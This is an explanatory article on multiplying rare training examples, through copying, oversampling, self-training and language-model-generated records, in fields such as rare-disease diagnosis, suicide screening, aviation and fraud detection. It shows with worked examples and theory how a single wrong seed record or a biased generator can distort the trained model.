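# Multiplying rare training examples with model-generated data in high-stakes fields, and how errors spread

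## What is amplified, and why in rare domains?

In machine learning, amplification means producing many training examples from a few real ones. A developer who has only a few dozen records of a disease and wants a model to recognise it can copy those records, blend them, or have a language model write more like them. Each real example used this way is called a seed, and the number of training examples derived from it is the amplification factor. Developers usually amplify data to rebalance the training mix, so that rare examples carry more weight than their natural share. Artificially produced training data, however it is made, is called synthetic data.

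A rare domain is a subject, class or group with few real examples in the training data, though it may be common outside that data. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that a fact rarely found in a general web crawl may be elementary in contract law.

A field is high-stakes when an error in it can cause serious harm and is hard to notice before it does. *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,507 rare-disease patients and relatives in Europe. About 73% reported at least one misdiagnosis, and 59% of those said it had prevented access to the most suitable care. Those errors were made by humans, and a language model's errors are harder to notice. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites a well-established finding that models fabricate more about a concept the rarer it is in their training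 data, and in healthcare and law, people often turn to a model because they lack the expertise to check it. Most of the evidence on amplification in high-stakes fields comes from medicine, and conclusions about law or accident prevention are partly drawn from it by analogy.

A hospital data set might have 10,000 records, of which 40 belong to a rare class and one of those 40 is wrong. If the developer uses a model to generate more examples from the 40, what happens to the wrong record and to the model trained on the expanded data?

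### Why the natural mix serves rare cases badly

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average error over all the examples, and common material makes up most of that average. Badhe and colleagues describe this using the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each adjustment. A fact's expected contribution to the gradient is proportional to its frequency in the data, and later updates from common material often overwrite what a rare fact contributed. In the hospital's data, a model that never names the rare class still matches 9,960 of the 10,000 labels. A model can therefore score well overall while failing completely on a rare class, such as an uncommon but aggressive subtype of cancer.

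Language models show the same pattern with facts. Researchers call rarely mentioned facts long-tail knowledge. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% to above 55% as the count went from 10 documents to 10,000. The questions with few documents do not seem to be harder in themselves, because human annotators given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. The team also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many documents, so the link is probably causal.

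Larger models do better overall, but they still do worse on rare topics than on common ones. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers automatically. The references were better on topics with more scholarly works. Among 16 models whose size was known and comparable, size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variance in reference quality.

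For the strongest models, the problem is now partly one of recall, since a model may store a rare fact and still fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 could reproduce 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia when the prompt contained the passage leading up to the fact. When asked ordinary questions about the facts it had stored, Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled 84.6% of those from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Letting it reason first added 20.1 points on the rare facts and 11.3 on the popular ones. Wikipedia is an easy test, though, because a disease with only a handful of published case reports is much rarer in training data than the subject of an unpopular encyclopedia page.

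*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a base model (one with no further training as an assistant) to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts. This theoretical minimum error rate applies to arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn. Diseases do have patterns, so it does not carry over to diagnosis as it stands.

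Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested diagnosis in *MIMIC-RD* by giving five open models the symptoms and findings from the hospital notes of 145 patients with rare diseases, about 128 items per patient. The best model included the right disease among its ten suggestions only 40% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the list format probably lowered their scores. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that their own model lost between a third and three fifths of its accuracy when given bare symptom lists instead of full hospital records. The 40% therefore suggests that the task is difficult, but it is a poor measure of what current systems can do.

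### Why real examples stay few

For most rare diseases, there are hardly any more records to collect because so few people have them. In Europe a disease counts as rare when it affects fewer than 5 people in 10,000, but most rare diseases are far rarer than that. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, used Orphanet, a reference database that listed 6,172 rare diseases, and found that 84.5% of those they analysed affect fewer than one person in a million. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* estimates that there are 11,743 patients across 3,135 rare diseases in the country, an average of fewer than four per disease.

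Existing cases can also be hard to find. Hospitals index diagnoses by International Classification of Diseases (ICD) code, and a search by code cannot isolate a disease that has no specific code. *Pareto-principle in rare disease education* found a specific code in the German version of the ICD for only 153 of 454 rare diseases, all of them from the more common end of the range.

*Large language models and synthetic health data* (Smolyak, Bjarnadóttir and colleagues, 2024) describes how privacy law and institutional caution limit what hospitals may share. Amplification is still subject to this constraint and can worsen it. Badhe and colleagues note that models are most likely to reproduce rare training examples word for word, and giving these examples extra weight raises the risk of exposing personal details.

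The last shortage is of specialists who can identify a case correctly. A study of 324 Spanish patients, summarised in *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, identified physicians' lack of knowledge or experience as the main cause of late diagnosis. Across Europe, Faye and colleagues put the average time from first symptoms to confirmed diagnosis at 4.7 years. The median is about nine months, but a minority of patients wait very long. Until the diagnosis is confirmed, a patient's record may carry a wrong label or none. The same few specialists would also have to check any examples that a developer generates.

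### Four ways to amplify

The simplest way to amplify rare records is to copy them or to multiply their weight in the average error, which has the same effect on that average. Copying adds no new information, and it repeats any mistakes in the records. Badhe and colleagues describe GradTail, a method that raises the weight of rare words during training. They warn that the model may lose some of what it had learned from common material.

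Interpolation creates new records that lie between real ones. From two patients with the same rare disease, one aged 30 with a blood value of 4 and one aged 50 with a blood value of 6, it can create an artificial patient aged 40 with a blood value of 5. This assumes that anything between two members of a class also belongs to the class. Adding copies or interpolated variants of a minority class is commonly called oversampling.

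A model can also label unlabelled data. Labels produced this way and used for training as if they were true are called pseudo-labels, and training a model on its own labels or answers is called self-training. In *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions without an answer key. Each model then answered again after being shown three of its own earlier responses to similar questions, and trained on the 20% of questions where its second answers differed most from its first. In a rare domain, the labelling model would have learned the class from the few real records, so every new label would depend on all of those records and the amplification factor would have no exact value.

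Finally, a language model can write new cases. For their diagnostic model, RaDaR, Chen and colleagues combined 49,170 published case reports with 104,666 synthetic ones. For each disease, they drew 30 sets of symptoms from the Orphanet database, choosing frequent symptoms more often. They made a few symptoms vaguer, mixed in a few from similar diseases, and dropped some from the longer lists. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned each set into a case narrative without the disease name, then was given the name and corrected whatever did not fit. Because each narrative starts from a database entry rather than a patient, an error in one entry could reach any of the 30 narratives written from it.

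### A model's own output and a teacher's

Self-generated data are training data written or labelled by the model that will learn from them, or by an earlier version of that model. *A Survey on Data Synthesis and Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this from distillation, in which a stronger teacher model produces data for a weaker student. For example, in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters labels generated questions for smaller students, which train first on these noisy data and then on human-annotated examples. The paper finds distillation most useful when data are scarce, as they are in every rare domain.

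The source of the errors depends on whether a model learns from a separate teacher or from its own output. A separate teacher also makes mistakes, but not all of them are the student's, so a disagreement between the two carries some information. Wang and colleagues observe that when a model teaches itself, teacher and student often share the same errors, so their agreement may be mere copying. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model trained on its own unfiltered answers did worse on two versions of a coding benchmark than before the training, while training on answers that had passed its own checks improved the model.

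The distinction between self-generated data and data from another model is less clear in real projects. The RaDaR team used DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, to write the diagnostic reasoning for the first stage of training, but RaDaR had started from a model that was already distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the second stage, RaDaR answered 4,750 of the cases several times, and training pushed it towards its correct answers and away from its incorrect ones. These answers were self-generated, but each case had a diagnosis on file to check them against.

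### Three kinds of fault

A wrong seed is a real record that is already false before anyone multiplies it. Such records are common where developers select cases by diagnostic code. Holly, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Code Ambiguity and Misclassification of Adults With Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, checked the adults in one US health system whose records carried codes for this inherited muscle-wasting disease. Molecular testing had confirmed it in only 27% of them. For a set of mostly common conditions, *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement* found the codes right about 94% of the time when a patient had at least two of them. Some of the errors occurred because staff entered the code for osteoporosis when ordering the test, before any result. Automatic reading of notes also produces errors. In the hospital sample behind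 MIMIC-RD, a language-model pipeline flagged 223 patients as having a rare disease, and human annotators confirmed 145. Assuming that one record in 40 is wrong is mild compared with these figures.

A generator can also add errors that no seed contained. The answers a model writes for its own training may be partly or wholly wrong, and *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) notes that training directly on such answers passes the errors on. Some of these errors are easy to recognise. Smolyak and colleagues cite a comparison of older health-record generators, all of which, to varying degrees, assigned sex-specific diagnoses to patients of the wrong sex. A plausible but false symptom of a rare disease is much harder to spot, and the rarer the disease, the more likely a language model is to invent one.

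A generated record may omit an important detail even if every statement in it is true. *On-Policy Self-Training* notes that the reasoning a model writes for itself may also leave out important aspects of the problem. Generated patients may all look like the textbook case, which is why Chen and colleagues withheld the disease name from GPT-4o in the first round. When successive models train on earlier models' output, these losses can build up into model collapse, a decline in variety and accuracy. Whole diseases can also be missing. RaDaR's training data lacks nearly 2,000 rare diseases because nobody has recorded which symptoms go with them, and reading the synthetic cases one at a time would not reveal the gap.

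## What do high-stakes fields gain from multiplying rare examples?

Some amplification methods not only rebalance the training mix but also add knowledge that the seed examples lack. A tumour is the same tumour when the scan is turned upside down, so rotated copies teach a model to ignore orientation. A language model that writes patient histories from a database entry also draws on the medical texts in its training data. To measure the benefit, a developer has to train the same model with and without the added examples and test both versions on real cases left out of training.

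### Rare diseases

Most of the evidence on rare diseases comes from medical imaging. *Data Augmentation and Synthetic Data Generation in Rare Disease Research* (Finetti, Roncaglia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 118 studies that multiplied data on more than eighty rare diseases. The earliest appeared in 2018, and 27 appeared in the first eight months of 2025. About 70% of the studies worked with images and 20% with clinical records. Simple transformations, mostly rotating images or adjusting their brightness, made up 49% of the methods. Deep generative models, which learn to produce new images or records, made up 26%, and oversampling 10%. Image sets grew about threefold on average in the studies that gave figures, but fewer than a third of the studies reported the size of their data both before and after.

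The review reports that models trained with generated data consistently improved. In one case, generated retinal scans doubled the training set for rare eye diseases and improved classification. But the reviewers left out studies in which augmentation had failed, which partly explains the consistency. They also found that most studies judged the added data only by how well the trained model performed. Few validated the generated samples themselves, and assessment by independent clinicians or against outside data was limited, though the review gives no count for either.

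About half of the methods in the review are also among the safest. Rotating a picture of a leukaemia cell doesn't change the diagnosis, but rewriting a patient's history might. Success with rotated images is therefore weak support for having a language model write case histories.

Evidence from within a single specialty is scarce. Of the 228 studies of synthetic health data gathered in *Synthetic data in rheumatology* (Venerito, Morrone and colleagues, 2026), only 13 dealt with a rheumatic disease. Extra examples would clearly be useful in rheumatology, because some of its most dangerous complications often occur in fewer than 5% of patients even in dedicated registries. Yet several of the 13 studies did not multiply examples at all. Three simulated the biology of rheumatoid arthritis, and the only randomised trial tested a decision aid for knee osteoarthritis, which is a common disease.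 One of the studies closest to the hospital example used added data to classify a lymphoma in patients with Sjögren's syndrome, an autoimmune disease, and classification improved.

The reviewers used their own ten-item checklist to rate one of the 13 studies high, eight moderate and four low. Six studies fully assessed whether the generated data were useful, four fully assessed whether they resembled real data, and one shared its code. Venerito and colleagues add that failed experiments are less likely to be published, which biases their sample toward successes, as the exclusion rule does in the rare-disease review.

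### Records written by a language model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner before-and-after comparison in *Self-Reinforcing Controllable Synthesis of Rare Relational Data via Bayesian Calibration*. Their method, RDDG, uses a language model to write new rows for a table of records. It picks representative real rows, has the model infer how the columns relate, and turns the answer into rules. The model then writes rows in batches. After each batch, a program compares the new rows with real ones on their averages, spread, correlations and overall distribution, and the result guides the model's next batch.

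One of the data sets covered 3,711 people, of whom 231 had a thyroid disorder. Adding 1,000 rows written by GPT-3.5 raised the share of sick people that classifiers recognised from 82.8% to 88.0%, but the share of healthy people they correctly cleared fell from 99.6% to 99.2%. The classifiers were tested on a fifth of the data, so they found two or three more sick people and raised about three more false alarms.

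The gain was larger on a travel company's records, where the share of departing customers that the classifiers recognised rose from 56.5% to 78.2%. On a credit data set with two classes of nearly equal size, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares recognised in each class) rose only from 72.2% to 72.5%. This pattern is consistent with much of the benefit coming from rebalancing rather than from new information in the generated rows. The experiment cannot confirm this, because none of the rival methods simply copied the rare rows.

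### Suicidal behaviour in short clinical notes

In *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes*, Villagomez-Garcia, Martínez-Miranda and Rodríguez-González (2026) amplified their data much more heavily and gained less. They had 374 notes from first interviews at a screening service in Mexico, most only a few dozen words long. Specialists had recorded a suicide attempt for 279 patients, planning for 48, suicidal thoughts for 36 and no suicidal behaviour for 11. Patients without suicidal behaviour were the rare class because the service mostly sees people after a crisis.

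The team multiplied the notes in three ways. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o made small edits, such as replacing words with synonyms, which roughly tripled the data. Google Translate produced paraphrases by translating notes into another language and back. GPT-4o also wrote about 7,000 new notes, or 19 for every real one, from prompts that gave one example per class. If the prompts always used the same four examples, each example was the basis for about 1,750 notes.

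The test data contained no edited or generated text, so the scores reflect performance on real patients. For the main task, separating patients with suicidal behaviour from those without, the team reserved all 11 real negative notes for testing, so all of the final classifier's training examples of non-suicidal patients came from GPT-4o. When real cases are rare, each one kept for testing is a significant loss to the training data. Chen and colleagues held back up to three published cases per disease to test their diagnostic model, which could leave the rarest diseases in their data with only synthetic narratives for training.

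The table gives the results for the main task as macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms within each class and weights both classes equally. A classifier that labeled every patient suicidal would score 0.49 on the original 374 notes. The first three classifiers are standard statistical methods, the LSTM is a small neural network, and BETO is a Spanish language model.

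| Classifier | Original notes | With edits and back-translation | With generated notes | Generated notes only | Final set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Support vector machine | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | – | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| BETO | – | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

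Without augmentation, the three classifiers tested did no better than labelling every patient suicidal. Generated notes raised the support vector machine's score to 0.67, but most of that gain disappeared in the final set-up, which combined all three methods and withheld the real negative notes from training. In that set-up, it recognised 97% of the suicidal patients and about one of the 11 others (9%). The columns are not strictly comparable, because a classifier trained on the original notes must have learned from some of those 11. Even so, every classifier did worse on generated notes alone than on real notes with simple edits. This points to a generator mismatch, a difference between the distributions of generated and real examples.

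The team also tried to distinguish suicidal thoughts, planning and attempts. Full augmentation raised the weaker classifiers' scores by 0.03 to 0.07, but the best one, BETO, stayed at 0.36. BETO recognised only 3% of the patients with suicidal thoughts. The notes may contain too little information. Mental health specialists who read 20 of the real notes, with no other information, scored even lower than the classifiers, though 20 notes are too few for a firm comparison.

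### Driving, aviation, finance and law

The most striking gain outside medicine was in detecting trucks that carry trees. *M4World* (2026) describes a simulator that generates driving video. Its developers adapted it to these trucks using only a few real clips. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found 1% of the 99 annotated examples in a test set. Adding 500 generated clips to the training data raised this to 69.7%, and performance on the regular test set stayed the same. However, the 99 annotations may show far fewer distinct trucks, and the detection rate does not count false alarms.

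The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that improvement on generated scenes may not reduce risk on real roads. It also notes that the field has no standard way to measure how realistic generated scenes are or how well they cover rare events.

In *Generative augmentation of imbalanced flight records for flight diversion prediction*, Aly, Sharpanskykh and Hoekstra (2026) tried to predict at take-off which flights would divert to another airport. Their data had 127 diversions among about 61,000 flights, so they added artificial diversions, producing 1,000 with each generator before cleaning. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model ranks true diversions above other flights. Random guessing would score about 0.002. The classifier scored 0.066 with real data alone and between 0.28 and 0.44 with added diversions from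 three tuned neural generators. A simpler statistical generator mostly made the classifier worse, although its records matched the real ones well on standard statistics.

These gains are probably inflated because the team trained the generators on all 127 diversions, including those in the test set, and tuned them partly on the score it then reported. Adding very large numbers of artificial diversions, up to 200,000, also increased false alarms.

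The shortage of real diversions was also partly due to the choice of data, which covered one month of flights involving New York airports. An earlier European study that Aly and colleagues cite used 13.6 million flights, of which 0.2%, or about 27,000, diverted. Aviation researchers can often collect more real cases, which is rarely possible with a disease that affects one person in a million.

Studies of payment fraud often have plenty of transactions but few frauds to test on. In *Fraud is Not Just Rarity*, Giusti, Casu and colleagues (2025) used a public set of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. They kept generated frauds out of the test set, which held only 49 real ones, so a single fraud shifts the detection rate by about two percentage points. They added at most 100 generated frauds to the 394 real ones in the training data, partly because adding more stopped helping.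 They mainly object to the common practice of training generators on frauds alone, which they say tends to make classifiers overconfident.

There is even less evidence in law. *ASP2LJ* (2025) reports that models that predict court judgments do worse on rare kinds of case, and that earlier work with model-written cases still needed people to supply the judgments. Mao (2025), in *Exploring Selective Retrieval-Augmentation for Long-Tail Legal Text Classification*, improved results on two legal benchmarks with many rare categories by retrieving text from the existing training data, not by generating any. Neither result shows that generated cases help a model with real, rare legal questions.

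### Were the generated cases correct?

Most of these studies measured whether the added data raised a model's score, but few checked the examples themselves. The score can rise even if many of the added examples are wrong.

Sajja (2026), in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, found that synthetic data can be useful for training a classifier even when it reproduces fraud patterns poorly. Of four generators, CTGAN produced the second most useful training data, scoring 0.798 on a standard measure of classification, compared with 0.903 for real data. But it was the worst of the four at reproducing fraud rings, in which several accounts share devices or internet addresses. Its error was about 100 times the difference between two random halves of the real data. CTGAN generates each row independently, so it cannot reproduce a pattern that exists only across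 rows.

Aly and colleagues checked the generated flight records for routes that did not occur in the historical data. Before tuning, about nine in ten records from one of their generators had such routes. After tuning, the share was between 14% and 30% for the three neural generators, and the team deleted those records. They also found flights whose time in the air was implausible for the distance, but had no filter to remove them.

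The feedback in RDDG compares whole batches, so a single wrong row would barely affect it. The method's diagram may show such a row. The real patient with an underactive thyroid has high TSH, the hormone that stimulates the gland, and low T3, a thyroid hormone. The generated patient with the same diagnosis has unremarkable TSH and very high T3, which does not fit an underactive thyroid. The row may be only an illustration, but the procedure has no step that would reject it.

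In the Spanish study, five psychologists read a sample of 20 generated notes mixed with 20 real ones and assigned a diagnosis to each. The team reports that most of the generated notes matched their intended labels, but gives no figure. When specialists did the same exercise with 20 real notes, they chose the recorded diagnosis a quarter of the time, so their agreement with the generated labels is weak evidence that those labels were right.

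In *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) warn of unwarranted confidence in medical models trained on artificial data. Their example is a developer who generates 1,000 patient records from ten Native American people and so treats a diverse population as uniform. They suggest limits on how far the synthetic data may diverge from the real data, how much sensitivity a model may lose in under-represented groups, and how easily someone could re-identify a patient. A data set could stay within all three limits and still contain the hospital's one false record and every example derived from it.

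## When does copying an error make it more harmful?

The hospital's training data contain 9,960 common records and 40 rare ones, one of which is wrong. To balance the two classes, the developer copies each rare record until it appears 249 times, which increases the training set to 19,920 records. The wrong record still makes up one in forty of the rare class, but its share of all the training data rises from 0.01% to 1.25%. Some methods favour difficult records, and the last column shows the result if such a method gives the wrong record five times the weight of any other rare record.

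| | Original data | Balanced by equal copying | Balanced, wrong record weighted five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearances of the wrong record | 1 | 249 | about 1,132 |
| Share of the rare class | 2.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| Share of all training data | 0.01% | 1.25% | 5.7% |

### What the error competes with

Suppose the wrong record belongs to a patient who does have the rare disease, but it gives a blood value 4 units too high. The average for the rare class is then 0.1 too high. Copying all 40 records equally doesn't change that average, because the wrong record still makes up one-fortieth of the class.

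A wrong diagnosis is more dangerous to copy. Suppose a patient with a common illness is mislabeled as having a rare disease, and 30 correctly labeled records look just like this patient's. In the original data, one of these 31 records carries the rare label, so a well-fitted model gives such a patient about a 3% chance of having the rare disease. After balancing, the wrong record and its copies make up 249 of 279 matching records, and the estimate rises to 89%.

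In principle the developer can reverse this. Equal copying multiplies the odds of the rare disease by about 249 for every patient, so dividing the odds by 249 restores the original estimates. That also removes the boost to the 39 correct records. But a large network may memorise a record that appears 249 times in its training data, and then adjusting the odds will not help.

Generated records are harder to correct for than extra weight on the rare class. In *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026) prove that adding generated records has the same effect as weighting the rare class more heavily, plus a distortion that vanishes only if the generated records have the same distribution as real ones. They then applied the best possible single correction to each trained model's odds. This restored the original calibration (the match between predicted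 probabilities and actual frequencies) of models trained with class weights. Where the classes overlapped, it failed to do so for 86% of the models trained with generated records.

One study compared 91 oversampling methods with doing nothing, weighting the classes or moving the decision threshold. The best method typically beat the best of these simple alternatives by less than 0.01 in F1 score. Calibration got worse in 77–93% of cases. The study covered tables of measurements and generators that learn only from those tables, so a language model with relevant medical knowledge might still do better.

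Methods that concentrate on difficult cases can distort the rare class itself. Boosting, for example, trains a series of simple models, each time giving extra weight to the records that earlier models got wrong. A false label often makes a record hard to predict correctly, so the record's weight can keep rising. With five times the weight of each of the other rare records, it makes up 5/44 of the class, or about 11%. If it contained the blood-value error described earlier, the class average would be 0.45 too high instead of 0.1. Ordinary random copying is much less lopsided. At this scale, the wrong record would appear 249 times, give or take 16.

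### Copies add weight but not evidence

Balancing gives the rare class 9,960 records, but they still describe only 40 patients. A similar problem arises when researchers randomise whole classes or hospital departments instead of individuals, because people in the same group resemble each other. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect, as 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between its members. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, a study needs 1.95 times as many people as it would if people in the same group were independent of each other.

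All the records derived from one seed form such a group. Dividing the total number of rare records by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent records that would pin down an average equally well. For n seeds with m records from each, it is:

effective sample size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Exact copies have a correlation of 1, so the 9,960 records count as only 40 independent records. If variants of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 80, and at 0.1 about 386. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* (2017) puts most correlations in practice between 0 and 0.2, but records written from a single seed could easily be more alike than students in a class. Generating more variants of each seed hardly helps, because the formula approaches n/r as m grows. At a correlation of 0.5, the records can never count as more than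 80.

A low correlation can also be misleading. A developer could lower it to 0.5 by adding random noise to every copy. The result would be equivalent to 80 noisy records, which estimate the class average no better than the 40 originals did. The gain is real only if the variants differ in the ways real patients do, and knowledge of those differences has to come from outside the 40 records.

Xia and Klusowski (2026) reach a matching result for classifiers in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*. They prove an upper limit on the error of a model trained with random copies. Apart from minor factors, it equals the limit for a model trained on a balanced set of real records twice as large as the set of seeds. For the hospital, that means 80 records, about half of them rare, however many copies the developer makes. The model's error may be below the limit, but the proof gives no reason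 to expect extra copies to reduce it.

Copied errors also don't cancel out as independent ones can. Suppose the hospital had 9,960 real rare records from different patients, with the same 2.5% error rate. About 249 would be wrong, as many as in the copied set, but the mistakes would differ. Some blood values would be too high and others too low, so most of their effect on the average would cancel. The 249 copies are all wrong in the same direction, so averaging them returns the original error. Collecting records independently doesn't prevent errors that share a cause, though. If staff always enter a disease's code when they order the test for it, new records will repeat the mistake much as copies do.

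With so few seeds, the error rate after balancing also depends heavily on luck. If each record has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, 40 records have a 64% chance (1 − 0.975⁴⁰) of containing at least one error and a 26% chance of containing two or more. One developer may therefore have no wrong records after balancing and another 498, even if both drew their seeds from the same source. By contrast, 9,960 independent records would almost always contain between 200 and 300 wrong ones.

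### The two costs of imbalance and generation

When a developer generates new records instead of copying old ones, the generator can add its own mistakes. *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) uses a derivation of only a few lines to separate the harm these mistakes cause from the harm caused by imbalance.

Let A be a model's average error on common cases, B its average error on real rare cases, and S its average error on generated ones. The developer wants a model that does well on both classes, so the quantity to minimise is the balanced risk:

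balanced risk = ½A + ½B

Training minimises something else. If common, real rare and generated records make up shares a, b and s of the training data, the training risk is:

training risk = aA + bB + sS

The shares add up to 1, so b = 1 − a − s. Substituting this into the training risk gives B + a(A − B) + s(S − B). In the same form, the balanced risk is B + ½(A − B). Subtracting one from the other leaves:

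training risk = balanced risk + (a − ½)(A − B) + s(S − B)

Here A − B is the asymmetry between the classes and S − B is the generator mismatch. In the hospital's original data, a is 0.996 and s is 0. A model that never diagnoses the rare disease has A = 0 and B = 1, so its balanced risk is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The asymmetry term subtracts 0.496, leaving a training risk of 0.004, which looks reassuring.

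Adding 9,920 generated records lowers a to exactly ½ and removes the asymmetry term. But generated records then make up 49.8% of the training data, and the 40 real rare records only 0.2%. If a model is wrong on 5% of the generated cases and 30% of the real rare ones, the training risk is about 12 percentage points too low, and almost nothing in the training data corrects it. The theory treats the real rare records as correct, so it accounts for a wrong seed through the records generated from that seed, as part of the mismatch.

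### Why more data may not repair the damage

Adding a constant to the training risk would not change which model minimises it. The asymmetry and mismatch terms therefore affect the choice of model only if they vary with the model's parameters. At the model with the lowest balanced risk, a tiny change in the parameters neither raises nor lowers that risk. If such a change does raise or lower the sum of the two extra terms, training moves to a different model.

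Ma and Zhang show that the distance it moves is at least the combined slope divided by a constant. They also assume that the balanced risk rises at least with the square of the distance from its minimum. It follows that the trained model's excess risk, which is its balanced risk minus that of the best model, has a lower bound:

excess risk ≥ constant × (combined slope)² + a remainder that vanishes as the data grow

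The constant depends on the shape of the risk curves, not the number of records. Doubling the slope quadruples the minimum damage, and collecting more data in the same proportions with an equally poor generator does not reduce that minimum. The proof concerns large samples with a fixed number of variables, so it is only a guide for a hospital with 40 rare records.

### When generated examples cannot help

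Rebalancing helps when the two classes need different models. The best parameters for common patients usually differ from the best ones for rare patients, so the best balanced model is a compromise, and giving the rare class more weight moves training towards it. Ma and Zhang call this local asymmetry.

Sometimes the same parameters are best for both classes, a condition called local symmetry. In one example, the two classes are mirror images, so whatever a model learns about one also holds, reversed, for the other. A model can then learn the right rule from the common records alone. Imbalance is not the main problem, and generated records mostly add mismatch.

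Ma and Zhang simulated adding extra rare records to a dataset of 100 rare and 2,000 common records, each described by 20 variables. Extra records drawn from the true rare distribution lowered the model's error. Records from three realistic generators did not, and adding more of them typically made the model worse. One generator used the exact shape of the rare class and estimated only its centre from the 100 records, but even the small mismatch between the estimated and true centres cancelled the benefit.

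The running example probably falls under local asymmetry, because a rare disease is unlikely to be the mirror image of everything else a hospital treats. Generated records can help in this case, but the number the developer adds still matters.

### Why full balancing may be the wrong amount

Full balancing removes the asymmetry term but leaves the mismatch with nearly half the weight. This does little harm if the generator is almost perfect. Ma and Zhang's proof requires a mismatch well below one divided by the square root of the number of common records, which is about 0.01 for the hospital. A generator that learns only from the 40 rare records can at best get the mismatch down to something on the order of 1/√40, or 0.16.

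With a less accurate generator, adding more or fewer records than balancing requires can be better, because the remaining imbalance offsets some of the generator's error. Ma and Zhang give an example with two measurements. On the first, common patients centre on 0 and rare patients on 1, but generated patients centre on 0.5, as if the generator wrote mostly mild cases. A model trained on the balanced set then learns the wrong rule however much data it has. The bias disappears only with four times as many generated records as balancing requires, which would be 39,680 for the hospital. If the generator instead exaggerates the disease and its patients centre on 1.5, the same formula gives only 0.8 times the balancing amount.

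The offset works because the generator's error lies along the same line as the difference between the classes. In a second version of the example, the generator gets the first measurement right but shifts the other, on which real rare and common patients do not differ. Changing the number of generated records cannot remove this bias unless they make up a vanishing share of the data. An invented symptom may well be an error of this second kind. Even when the offset works, the generated records are still inaccurate. In the first version, about 80% of the best training set would be patients whose cases are too mild on average.

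### More common records do not remove generator bias

Nakada, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about fully balanced data in *Theoretical Foundations of Synthetic Oversampling and Augmentation*. They compare the error on each class with the best balanced model's error on that class. Part of the gap comes from random variation and shrinks with the square root of the number of common records, so it would fall to a tenth if the hospital collected a hundred times as many. The rest comes from the generator's bias and does not shrink as raw data accumulate. For two classes, the weight on that bias is (9,960 − 40)/(2 × 9,960), or 49.8%, the same as in Ma and Zhang's formula.

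Near the best balanced model, a small shift in the parameters raises one class's error by almost exactly as much as it lowers the other's. A small generator bias therefore changes the balanced risk only in proportion to its square, but it can change the rare class's error in direct proportion. A developer who watches only the balanced score could miss higher error for patients in the rare class.

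The theorem assumes that the bias becomes small as the seed data grow. Nakada and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can make the bias small if its prompt contains enough examples. Their proof shows that such a transformer exists, but it doesn't establish that any particular language model is one. Rare domains also lack the additional seed data that would reduce the bias.

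Their experiments look more encouraging. The researchers trained classifiers on 100 rare and 600 common records. They weighted both classes equally and measured log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For predicting hospital readmission among diabetes patients, the loss was 1.83 with random copying and 1.08 with records written by GPT-2, an early language model.

However, the team had fine-tuned GPT-2 on all the training data, which came from a source with more than 100,000 records, not just on the 700 records given to the classifier. A hospital with 40 rare records does not have that extra data. The score of 1.08 is also poor, since giving every patient a 50% chance of readmission would score 0.69.

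### Choosing the amount on real cases

A developer rarely knows in which direction a generator is wrong. Ma and Zhang therefore suggest trying several amounts of synthetic data and keeping the one that works best on real data. They call this Validation-Tuned Synthetic Size. The developer splits the real records into, say, five parts and chooses a range of multipliers around 1, where 1 means full balancing. For each multiplier, the developer sets aside each part in turn, generates records from the other four, trains a model and measures its balanced loss on the part set aside. The developer then picks the multiplier with the lowest average loss and retrains on all the data.

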